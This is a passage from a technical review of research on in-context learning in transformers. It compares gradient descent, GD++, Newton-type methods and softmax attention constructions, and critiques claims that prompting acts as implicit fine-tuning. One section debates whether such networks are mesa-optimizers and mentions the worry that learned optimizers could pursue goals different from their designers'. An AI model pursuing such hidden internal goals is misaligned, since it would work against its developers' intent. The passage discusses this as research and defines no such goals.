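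They also calculated $\gamma$ from the trained weights of looped networks. It was 0.179 for prompts with ten demonstrations, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. These are close to the values that minimize the condition number, which were computed separately using the eigenvalues of the data. With 25 demonstrations, the condition number becomes very large once $\gamma$ passes 0.1, just above the trained value of 0.099.

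The evidence that the five-layer network implements GD++ is weaker and comes mostly from comparing outputs. Averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss for most random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scale factors that can move between layers, which their correction didn't cover. The network's behaviour also matched GD++ less closely on data far outside the training range.

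Ahn and colleagues added theoretical support with another theorem, which shows that some weights of the GD++ form make the gradient of the training loss zero or arbitrarily close to it, so training could stop there. When the input variances differ, the form also includes a preconditioner, the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. They then trained three-layer networks on such data, and the weights converged to the predicted form with a loss near zero. The theorem doesn't show that these weights are the best ones, and Ahn and colleagues proved that other stationary points exist. They also trained only the parts of the matrices that the theorem covers, so the network could not have learned something very different.

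Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, made a more direct comparison. They trained some networks that could only run GD++, with two adjustable numbers per layer, and others with no restriction on their matrices. The prompts had 20 demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs. Without noise in the labels, the losses were:

| Layers | GD++ only | Unrestricted |
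|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | 1.768 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.00010 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |

GD++ accounts for nearly all of the improvement with depth. But the unrestricted networks' loss is about a quarter lower than that of GD++ at two layers and about a third lower at three, so they must be doing something that GD++ leaves out.

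Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that part of the gradient-descent picture holds for any linear transformer. At every layer, the value in the query's label position is the result of applying a weight vector to the query's original input, and that vector depends only on the demonstrations. Any linear transformer that does well on regression will therefore look as if it improves a weight vector layer by layer, so evidence is needed only for the rule it uses to improve that vector.

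### The case for a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that the rule is not gradient descent at all. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature. For regression the exact solution is

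$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where, in their notation, the inputs are the rows of $X$. The difficult part is inverting the matrix $S = X^\top X$. The method that Fu and colleagues call Iterative Newton does this by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k,$$

which brings $M_k$ closer and closer to the inverse.

The rule is easiest to follow with single numbers. To find $1/4$ without dividing, start with the guess $m = 0.1$ and replace $m$ by $2m - 4m^2$ again and again. The relative error, $1-4m$, starts at 0.6 and then becomes 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Each iteration squares it. A step of gradient descent only multiplies the error by a constant, so going from an error of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ takes as many steps as it took to reach $10^{-4}$ from 1, while Newton's method needs one more iteration. In general, for condition number $\kappa$ and target error $\epsilon$, the number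 of steps grows as

$$\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)\ \text{ for Iterative Newton}.$$

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward networks, on prompts with up to 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. They then froze it and trained a new output layer on each layer's activations to find out what the network could predict at that depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps that gave the most similar errors.

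From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. The argument that the transformer works more like Newton's method than gradient descent depends more on these step counts than on the similarity of the errors, because both methods' errors were close to the transformer's. At the best match, the cosine similarity was 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent.

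In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues made the problem ill-conditioned. Half of the directions had variance 100 and the other half had variance 1, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt. A fixed preconditioner like the one in the single-layer theorem doesn't help here, because no single matrix suits all the prompts. The transformer performed as well as Newton's method did after 21 iterations, about the same number as for ordinary data. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

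These results make it very unlikely that such a network runs plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but they are weaker evidence about what it does instead. Fu and colleagues compared outputs and did not look for Newton's method in the weights, and the new output layers may do some of the computation. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also improved at a similar rate to the layers, so they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They did prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but their construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, and the trained network had 12.

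### GD++ is already close to Newton's method

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates and values of $\gamma$, GD++ reaches error $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows as $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$. This is the same rate as Iterative Newton, which Fu and colleagues present as a rival to gradient descent in explaining what transformers learn.

In their proof, the first layers only improve the condition number, and one gradient step follows at the end. While the condition number is large, each of these layers cuts it by at least a constant factor. Once it is close to 1, say $1+\delta$, the next layer brings it to about $1+\tfrac34\delta^2$. In the example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the excess over 1 fell from 0.38 to 0.07 to 0.003. The trained three-layer networks of Ahn and colleagues had a similar pattern, with small gradient steps in the first layers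 and large ones at the end.

A known lower bound rules out reducing the error this fast with any method that uses only gradients. The bound doesn't apply to GD++ because each layer recomputes $XX^\top$ from inputs that earlier layers have already multiplied by it. After $k$ steps of plain gradient descent, the highest power of the data matrix in the answer is about $k$. In GD++, the highest power in the transformed data matrix triples with every layer, and in Newton's method it roughly doubles with every iteration.

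The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the table above suggests that training finds similar ones. In the GD++ networks, adding a second layer divides the loss by 5, a third by a further 18, a fourth by about 190 and a fifth by about 870. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would divide the loss by a more nearly constant factor at each step. After five layers the gains shrink, perhaps because the losses are then so small that rounding errors matter.

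The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In deep linear networks, "gradient descent" is a fair name for how each layer changes the labels, but the whole stack converges like a second-order method. Fu and colleagues cite the GD++ theorem to support their view, but that doesn't mean their softmax network runs GD++. Near the solution, a layer of GD++ makes about as much progress as one Newton iteration, while each layer of their network made as much as three.

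Linear attention can also carry out Newton's method itself. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two linear attention layers are enough for one iteration of matrix inversion. This again shows that suitable weights exist, but there is no evidence that training on regression produces them.

### The algorithm depends on the data and the network

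Much of this dispute concerns clean data, where the exact solution is always right. When the labels are noisy, an exact fit also fits the noise. The best predictor is then ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, more strongly when the data is noisier. Akyürek and colleagues, whose transformers kept the softmax, found that the networks matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on depth and noise. Large networks came close to the statistically optimal predictor.

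Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on a harder version of the problem, in which each prompt had its own random noise level that the network had to estimate from the demonstrations. They measured each method's excess loss relative to ridge regression with the true noise level. With noise levels between 0 and 5, seven-layer networks restricted to GD++ had an excess loss of 0.344 and behaved as if every prompt were equally noisy. Unrestricted networks had an excess loss of 0.047, compared with 0.068 for ridge regression with a standard estimate of the noise and 0.049 for a version of ridge regression tuned to this problem.

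Networks with only four numbers per layer did as well as the unrestricted ones, which allowed Vladymyrov and colleagues to work out the method. Two of the numbers are those of GD++. A third shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their total size, much as ridge regression shrinks its predictions when there is more noise. The fourth mixes some of the labels into the inputs, and the effect appears one layer later. The next gradient step is multiplied by

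$$1 + \omega\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $r_i$ is what the best linear fit leaves unexplained in demonstration $i$. If $\omega$ is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps. This is still recognisably a relative of gradient descent, but nobody had written it down before finding it in a trained network.

The algorithm a linear transformer learns also depends on how it is trained. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a linear transformer that passes its output back through the same weights several times before giving the regression coefficients. Training with more passes pushed the solution towards a generic gradient-descent solver, which works on any dataset and not only on data like the training prompts. Performance on shifted data improved even though the loss on ordinary data was already zero. Several algorithms can therefore reach low loss on the training distribution, but only some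 of them are general.

Two other papers study the simplest case, fitting a line with a slope and an intercept. The exact formula for the slope divides one sum by another, but linear attention can only multiply and add. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent "implicitly calculates this division" by repeating those two operations. Newton's iteration does the same, but faster. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a trained linear-attention network reached an average squared error of 0.000058, which gradient descent matched after four steps with a learning rate of 0.5. The network seems too small to run four steps, since the known construction for this kind of prompt needs a slightly larger network to run just two. This suggests that the network uses a faster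 method than plain gradient descent even in this simple case, although someone could still find a more compact construction.

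## Softmax attention, nonlinear functions and sequence prediction

Most of the networks described so far used linear attention, fitted linear functions, received each input and its label in a single token, and were trained directly on regression. Language models differ on all four points. Researchers have removed these simplifications, usually one at a time, to test how much of the gradient-descent account still holds.

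### Why one softmax head is not enough

Let $s_i = k_i\cdot q$ be the score that attention gives to demonstration $i$, and let $\bar s$ be the average score. When the scores are small, $e^{s_i}$ is about $1+s_i$, and the softmax weight of demonstration $i$ is about $(1+s_i-\bar s)/N$. If the values are the labels, a softmax head outputs

$$\sum_i y_i\,\text{softmax}(s)_i \;\approx\; \bar y + \frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(s_i-\bar s).$$

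The sum on the right is nearly a gradient step from zero weights, but softmax also adds the average label $\bar y$, which is an error. In the earlier prompt with demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, the query (0, 0) makes every score zero, so a softmax head returns the average label, 0.5, but every rule of the form $y = w\cdot x$ gives 0.

Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax head to match the loss of one gradient step, whatever learning rate and initialization they tried. Adding a second head brought the loss much closer, because one head can subtract the other's offset. The trained weights showed this cancellation. When the researchers scaled each head's key-query matrix by that head's output weight and added the results, the off-diagonal entries almost vanished, leaving the diagonal matrix that gradient descent needs. The two-head layer still had trouble reaching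 the loss of gradient descent.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out what the heads learn. They trained single softmax layers on prompts with 40 slightly noisy demonstrations and five-dimensional inputs. Each trained head came down to two numbers, $\omega$, which multiplies the scores, and $\mu$, which multiplies the output. In the two-head layer, one head had $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other had the same values with minus signs. Together they compute

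$$\mu\sum_i y_i\,\big[\text{softmax}(\omega s)_i - \text{softmax}(-\omega s)_i\big] \;\approx\; \frac{2\omega\mu}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(s_i-\bar s).$$

The offset is gone, and $2\omega\mu\approx 0.91$ acts as the learning rate, which is close to 0.87, the best rate for a single step on noiseless prompts of this size.

A single head cannot use such a small $\omega$, because it would need a large $\mu$ to compensate, and $\mu$ also multiplies the offset. He et al. found that the head settled at $\omega\approx 0.52$ and $\mu\approx 1.42$. At that scale softmax is no longer close to linear, and the head works as a kernel regressor. It predicts a weighted average of the labels, giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query.

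Layers with more than two heads learned almost the same predictor as the two-head layer, and their error matched that of one gradient step. They also handled prompts longer than those they were trained on. Softmax divides by the number of demonstrations automatically, while a linear layer has that number built into its weights. The remaining difference from plain gradient descent is the subtraction of $\bar s$. For the query (1, 1) in the two-demonstration prompt, both scores are equal, so two opposite heads return 0 where a gradient step gives 0.5. The experiments use 40 random inputs, whose average is close to zero, so the effect there is small.

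### Softmax attention as gradient descent for classification

Softmax fits gradient descent better when the labels are classes. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and multiply each input by its label, $z_i = y_ix_i$. A weight vector $\theta$ classifies demonstration $i$ correctly if $\theta\cdot z_i$ is positive. With the exponential loss $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}$, the gradient divided by the loss is

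$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i z_i\,\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}.$$

The right-hand side is the output of a softmax head that uses each $z_i$ as both key and value and $-\theta$ as its query. A layer that adds this single head's output to $\theta$ takes an exact step of normalized gradient descent. The last token stores $\theta$, so one activation holds the whole learned rule, as in the nine-step construction of Akyürek and colleagues.

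Zhang and Cao also proved that training a single layer leads to this form, although they trained it to reproduce the result of a plain gradient step. They take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the ones they are trained to imitate. But the architecture largely forces this form, because softmax always divides by the sum of its exponentials. On their training data that sum hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so a fixed factor in the weights can largely undo the division. The theorem also doesn't show that training on labels alone would lead to this form, because the training target was a gradient step.

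Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained a network on labels alone. For each prompt, they drew five random unit vectors to represent the classes and labelled other unit vectors by the nearest class vector. The prompt contained 100 labelled vectors, 20 from each class, and a query for the network to classify. The loss was cross-entropy, which is also used to train language models.

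Their derivation starts with a model whose weights are zero and which therefore gives every class the same probability. After one gradient step, the scores of the classes are

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

where $y_i$ is now a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Linear attention can compute this sum. To get curved boundaries between classes, one can replace the dot product by a kernel $k(x_i,x_{\text{query}})$, which amounts to gradient descent on a linear model with many more features. A common choice is the RBF kernel, whose width $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length one it equals

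$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,e^{x\cdot x'/\sigma^2}.$$

Up to a constant, these are the exponentials that softmax attention computes before it divides by their sum. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the division as part of the learning rate, which becomes

$$\eta(X) \;\propto\; \frac{n}{\sum_i e^{x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}}.$$

The learning rate is low when many demonstrations lie near the query. Such regions often contain several classes, so a less confident answer makes sense there. The weight construction needs only two numbers. One multiplies the attention scores and sets the kernel width, and the other multiplies the labels and sets the overall learning rate.

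Dragutinović and colleagues tested the account by choosing the two numbers that gave the algorithm the lowest loss, then comparing its answers with those of a trained single-head layer on 512 prompts. With five-dimensional inputs, the algorithm and the layer had nearly the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class on each prompt. With ten dimensions they differed slightly, which the researchers attribute to unfinished training. With two dimensions, the attention was so sharp that the sensitivities were numerically unstable and could not be compared. Some trained networks also used a different strategy, attending to the demonstrations farthest from the query and ruling out their labels.

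They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Model | Tuned kernel width | Adaptive learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | no | no | worse than full softmax |
| Softmax, width fixed at 1 | no | yes | adaptive rate helps little |
| Kernel gradient descent | yes | no | accuracy of full softmax, higher loss |
| Full softmax | yes | yes | best |

The accuracy in the third row follows from the formula. The division scales the scores of all classes by the same factor, so it changes the model's confidence but not which class scores highest.

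Calling this gradient descent is partly a matter of taste. Ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model and applies it to every query, whereas here each query gets its own learning rate. The same formula also describes a vote among the demonstrations, weighted by their similarity to the query, a method that Nadaraya and Watson published in 1964. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer that starts from zero. They prefer the gradient-descent view because, with more layers, it explains how the error can shrink step by step. Dragutinović and colleagues tested only one attention layer, so their results cannot distinguish between the two views.

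The algorithm also depends on what the network can memorize. When Dragutinović and colleagues added a feed-forward network and reused the same 16 sets of class vectors throughout training, the layer first learned from the prompt, with weights resembling the construction. It then gradually lost this ability as it memorized the 16 sets. With 512 or more sets, in-context learning lasted much longer.

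### Fitting curves with a feed-forward network

A linear model can fit a curve if it receives suitable features. Suppose a feed-forward network turns each input $x_i$ into a feature vector $m(x_i)$ and leaves the label alone. An attention layer with the weights of Proposition 1 then takes a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2.$$

The prediction is still linear in $W$, but it can be any function that the features allow. The matching kernel is $m(x)\cdot m(x')$.

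Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, $y = a\sin(\rho + x)$, with a new amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$ for each prompt and ten demonstrations with inputs between −5 and 5. The problem looks nonlinear, but a standard identity gives

$$a\sin(\rho+x) = (a\sin\rho)\cos x + (a\cos\rho)\sin x.$$

If a network supplies $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ as features, attention therefore only has to solve a linear regression with two unknowns. In the experiment, the network had to learn its own features. It mapped each token to 40 numbers, passed them through a feed-forward network with 160 hidden units, and then applied one layer of linear attention.

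For comparison, they trained a second network from the same random start but fixed its attention layer to the gradient-descent construction, so only its features could adapt. The two networks produced similar curves both before and after the attention layer, and reached about the same loss. This supports the view that the stored weights hold features that suit the whole family of tasks, and the prompt determines how to combine them. It doesn't show that attention could learn a curve for which training had supplied no suitable features.

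### Copying labels next to inputs

When inputs and labels are in separate tokens, an earlier layer has to merge them before the one-layer construction can work. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can merge them if each token also includes a marker of its position. The layer's queries match the position marker of the next token, and its values copy that token's label into spare space beside the input. Softmax works well here because large scores let it put nearly all its weight on one token.

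A two-layer attention network trained on alternating inputs and labels reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. It took about ten times as long to train as a network that received each input and its label merged into one token. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the others. The timing suggests that the first layer learned to copy the next token, which allowed the second to take the gradient step. Training failed when the first layer used linear attention.

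Olsson and colleagues had described a similar two-layer circuit, the induction head, in language models in 2022. Its first layer copies information about each token into the next one. Its second layer looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts the token that followed, so after "Harry Potter ... Harry" it predicts "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that language models became better at in-context learning around the time these circuits formed. In the gradient-descent account, the first layer is the same, but the second fits a rule to the pairs instead of looking up the best match.

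### Models trained to predict sequences

All these experiments trained networks explicitly to learn from demonstrations, which, as Shen and colleagues object, is not how language models acquire the ability. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed this difference by training transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were still vectors of numbers. In the simplest task, each one followed from the last by

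$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise},$$

with a new random matrix $W^*$ for every sequence. To predict well, a network has to estimate $W^*$ from what it has seen so far, and each pair of neighbouring items can serve as a demonstration. In a harder version, the network saw only part of the system's state. In another, a random nonlinear function transformed the state at every step.

The first layer again learned to merge tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues checked this with probes, linear models trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but could recover little of the earlier items. When part of the state was hidden, probes recovered items 46 to 49. This matches the theory, because one observation is then not enough to reconstruct the state.

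In simplified networks that received merged tokens, a single layer of linear attention learned one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks needed another explanation, because gradient steps do not stack properly when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that most layers work on the current item, bringing it closer and closer to

$$\Big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t,$$

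where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier items and $1/\lambda$ penalizes large weights. One gradient step on the result gives the regularized least-squares prediction. As in GD++, most of the work goes into making the problem easier for gradient descent.

They looked for this computation in seven-layer transformers with softmax, feed-forward networks and LayerNorm, which rescales activations. Probes recovered both the next item and the transformed current item more accurately with each layer and with longer sequences. The result for the next item is weak evidence, since any network that improves its prediction layer by layer would show it. The result for the transformed item is more specific, because a network that only looked up similar cases would not need to compute it. Neither result shows that later layers use this information, since probes only test whether it is present in the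 activations.

The error curves add some support for the explanation. As sequences grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, so they had less freedom to fit the explanation to the result than they had with GD++.

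To test whether softmax mattered, another experiment replaced one softmax layer with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs, then measured the loss. With high-dimensional items, the swap made little difference in any layer after the first. The first layer needed softmax, as one would expect if its role is to copy.

This result counts against induction heads as the explanation on these tasks. For vectors, an induction head predicts

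$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{t'<t} s_{t'+1}\,\text{softmax}(\beta\, s_{t'}\cdot s_t),$$

with $\beta$ large enough to pick out the best match. Small values of $\beta$ bring softmax into its nearly linear range, where the formula resembles a gradient step plus the unwanted average. In high dimensions a close match is rare, and von Oswald and colleagues found that this kind of lookup got worse as the dimension grew, even with the best $\beta$, while least squares hardly suffered. Words recur exactly, so lookup may well serve language better than it serves these vectors.

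After training, the networks could solve regression prompts they had not been trained on, and they improved with more demonstrations. But their first layer merged every neighbouring pair, including each label with the unrelated input after it. These false demonstrations made the answers worse, and as demonstrations were added, the error rose briefly before it fell. Language models sometimes show the same early rise. Inserting a specially trained separator token between demonstrations improved the results considerably.

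### Close is not identical

Trained networks resemble gradient descent less closely as they become more realistic. The sensitivities of the single linear layer matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. Those of the layer with two softmax heads and the sine-wave network were close, but matched less well, and LayerNorm also lowered the similarity. A cosine similarity below 1 means the network computes a different function from gradient descent, and many sensible learning methods would resemble gradient descent on easy regression problems. For instance, the softmax network of Fu and colleagues made errors much like those of gradient descent, although it almost certainly uses a different method.

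Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the weaker match in their regression paper, and speculate that the loss in performance is negligible in deep, wide transformers. Later work explains part of the mismatch, at least for softmax, by showing that plain gradient descent was the wrong comparison. The trained layers matched much more closely once He and colleagues allowed for the subtraction of the average score, and Dragutinović and colleagues for the kernel and the adaptive learning rate. But "gradient descent" now covers a family of algorithms, and this looser definition is easier to satisfy. For deep transformers, the layer-swapping test shows that attention is nearly linear on some tasks, but none of these studies compared the full network's weights with a construction.

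### Are these networks mesa-optimizers?

Both papers led by von Oswald call the trained networks mesa-optimizers. In comments on the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad called the regression paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice." The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the label is vacuous for a system that cannot switch to a different objective, since any program maximizes some function if the function can be chosen afterwards.

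Nostalgebraist accepts that the trained linear layer carries out gradient descent on squared error, and denies only that it contains a general optimizer that was given squared error as its objective. Such an optimizer could take the gradient of any loss it received, whereas the layer computes one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient of squared error. Nothing in the layer represents squared error as a goal, and no prompt could make it minimize absolute error instead.

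One reply is that ordinary training code also has a fixed loss, and people still call it optimization. Another is that flexibility comes in degrees. A network might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or an engineer might change its loss by editing a few weights, and it is hard to say how much flexibility a network needs to count as an optimizer. The sequence-prediction networks have a little. Their first layer determines which pairs count as demonstrations, and the separator token changes how well it does so, but the loss on those pairs remains squared error.

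Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of "mesa-optimizer" is stricter than either paper's usage. It requires the system to search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. In the sequence-prediction paper, von Oswald and colleagues use the term to emphasize that the network learned its optimization procedure during training. They present their networks as a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled experiments.

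On that weaker definition, the claim holds for the linear networks, where researchers could check the weights, and is plausible for the deeper ones. This answers the doubt that training would ever produce an internal optimization procedure. Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that might pursue goals in the world that differ from those of their designers. We learn much less about those systems from this result, because the objective here is to fit the numbers in the prompt, which is also what the training rewarded.

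## Whether language models learn from demonstrations by gradient descent

The networks described so far were small and were trained on regression problems or sequences of vectors. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that such experiments do not explain large language models like GPT. Dai and colleagues, however, studied GPT models and argued that demonstrations act like a round of fine-tuning on the model's own attention layers. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strong correspondence, to distinguish it from the claim that a transformer trains a small model implicit in its computation.

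### Splitting attention in two

Suppose a prompt contains demonstrations followed by a query. Let the columns of $X'$ be the activations of the demonstration tokens, and the columns of $X$ those of the query's tokens. For the token it is working on, with attention query $q$, a head outputs

$$W_V[X';X]\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Dai and colleagues remove the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt d$. What remains is linear attention, which splits into a sum:

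$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ comes from the query's tokens alone, so it stands for the zero-shot model. The demonstrations contribute the other matrix, which by the dual form is a sum of outer products:

$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top.$$

Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" because they occupy the same position here as the error signals do in a gradient step. According to them, the model computes meta-gradients from the demonstrations and applies them to itself through attention.

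### No loss and no error

The algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention layer, even an untrained one, so the comparison with gradient descent is informative only if the loss is specified. Dai and colleagues don't specify one for $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. Their derivation also doesn't require $W_V$ to compute errors, whereas the construction of von Oswald and colleagues uses it to do so. The demonstrations change the output, as any extra text in the prompt would, but the change need not be an improvement.

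Fine-tuning also changes $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, and Dai and colleagues present this as something the two processes share. If fine-tuning changes the key and value matrices by $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$, multiplying out gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{FT}} = \Delta W_V XX^\top W_K^\top + W_V XX^\top \Delta W_K^\top + \Delta W_V XX^\top \Delta W_K^\top.$$

Every term contains the query's activations $X$, and none of these terms appears in $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. The two updates therefore have different forms. Both can be added to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, but this is weak evidence that they are alike, since one can write almost any change to a layer that way.

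Removing the softmax matters too. With softmax, let $\lambda$ be the total share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. The head then outputs

$$(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{query}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{demo}},$$

where $a_{\text{query}}$ is its output when it attends only to the query's tokens, and $a_{\text{demo}}$ its output when it attends only to the demonstrations. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the zero-shot output shrinks to a fifth of its size, whereas in the linear version it stays whole. From the second layer on, the query's activations have also absorbed information from the demonstrations, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ no longer describes a model that hasn't seen them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they use the linear form for "qualitative analysis" and that real attention may be more complex. Dherin and colleagues later found a rewriting that doesn't need this approximation.

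### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Because their argument rests on an approximation, Dai and colleagues also rely on experiments. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six datasets that involve classifying the sentiment of reviews (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), the topic of a news story (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB). Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same demonstrations in the same order, taking one step for each and updating only the key and value matrices. Some of the similarities they list between in-context learning and fine-tuning, such as the shared order and the restriction to attention, therefore result from how they set up the fine-tuning.

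Their first measure takes the queries that fine-tuning corrected, meaning those that the model got wrong zero-shot and right after fine-tuning, and counts how many of them prompting also corrected. The average was 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. These are the smaller model's results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Accuracy with demonstrations | Fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made |
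|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

The figures in the last column are less impressive when compared with those in the column before it. On SST2 and Subj, prompting did slightly worse on the queries that fine-tuning corrected than on queries in general. The accuracies also imply that on SST2 prompting corrected at least 75% of the zero-shot errors, so its corrections were bound to overlap heavily with the few that fine-tuning made. The overlap on SST5 is harder to explain this way, because prompting was right on only 45% of that dataset.

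The table also shows that demonstrations helped much more than fine-tuning on SST2, raising accuracy by 22 points rather than 3. On SST5, none of the 36 learning rates that Dai and colleagues first tried made the fine-tuned model better than the zero-shot one, so they had to search more finely. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the explicit fine-tuning they compared it with.

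Three other measures look inside the models:

- The change in attention outputs. For each layer, Dai and colleagues subtracted the zero-shot attention output from the output with demonstrations, did the same for the fine-tuned model, and took the cosine similarity of the two differences. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, and about zero when they replaced the fine-tuning difference with a random one.
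- Attention to the query's own tokens. The cosine similarity between the prompted model's attention scores and those of the original model was 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.44 and 0.43.
- Attention to the demonstrations. The ranking of demonstration tokens by attention had a correlation of about 0.2 with a comparable ranking for fine-tuning, against zero for random weights.

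A cosine of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees, so the two changes are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat, because in a space with many dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to most other vectors.

Dai and colleagues then tried to use the analogy to improve attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps, so they added a running average of past values to the attention output. They trained two models of 350 million parameters, one with momentum and one without. The one with momentum had slightly lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), 15.02 instead of 15.14, and higher average accuracy on six tasks with demonstrations, 54.7% instead of 51.9%. But these gains may have nothing to do with gradients, because a running average also gives recent tokens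 more weight, and Dai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this helps language modelling.

### Untrained models score about as high

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length one before subtracting. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning an unrelated random vector $r'$, each with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both new outputs have length $2\lVert z\rVert$, so after scaling the two changes are

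$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both changes contain $-z$, and their cosine similarity is $1/4$. So two unrelated changes can have a higher similarity than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues made a similar correction to the measure of attention to the query's tokens, comparing the changes in the attention scores. Dai and colleagues had compared the scores themselves, which remain similar if neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning changes them much.

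They then ran both procedures on models that could not have learned to learn from demonstrations. One had random weights throughout. The other kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input and output) and the trained layer norms, with everything else random. Averaging their results over five datasets gives:
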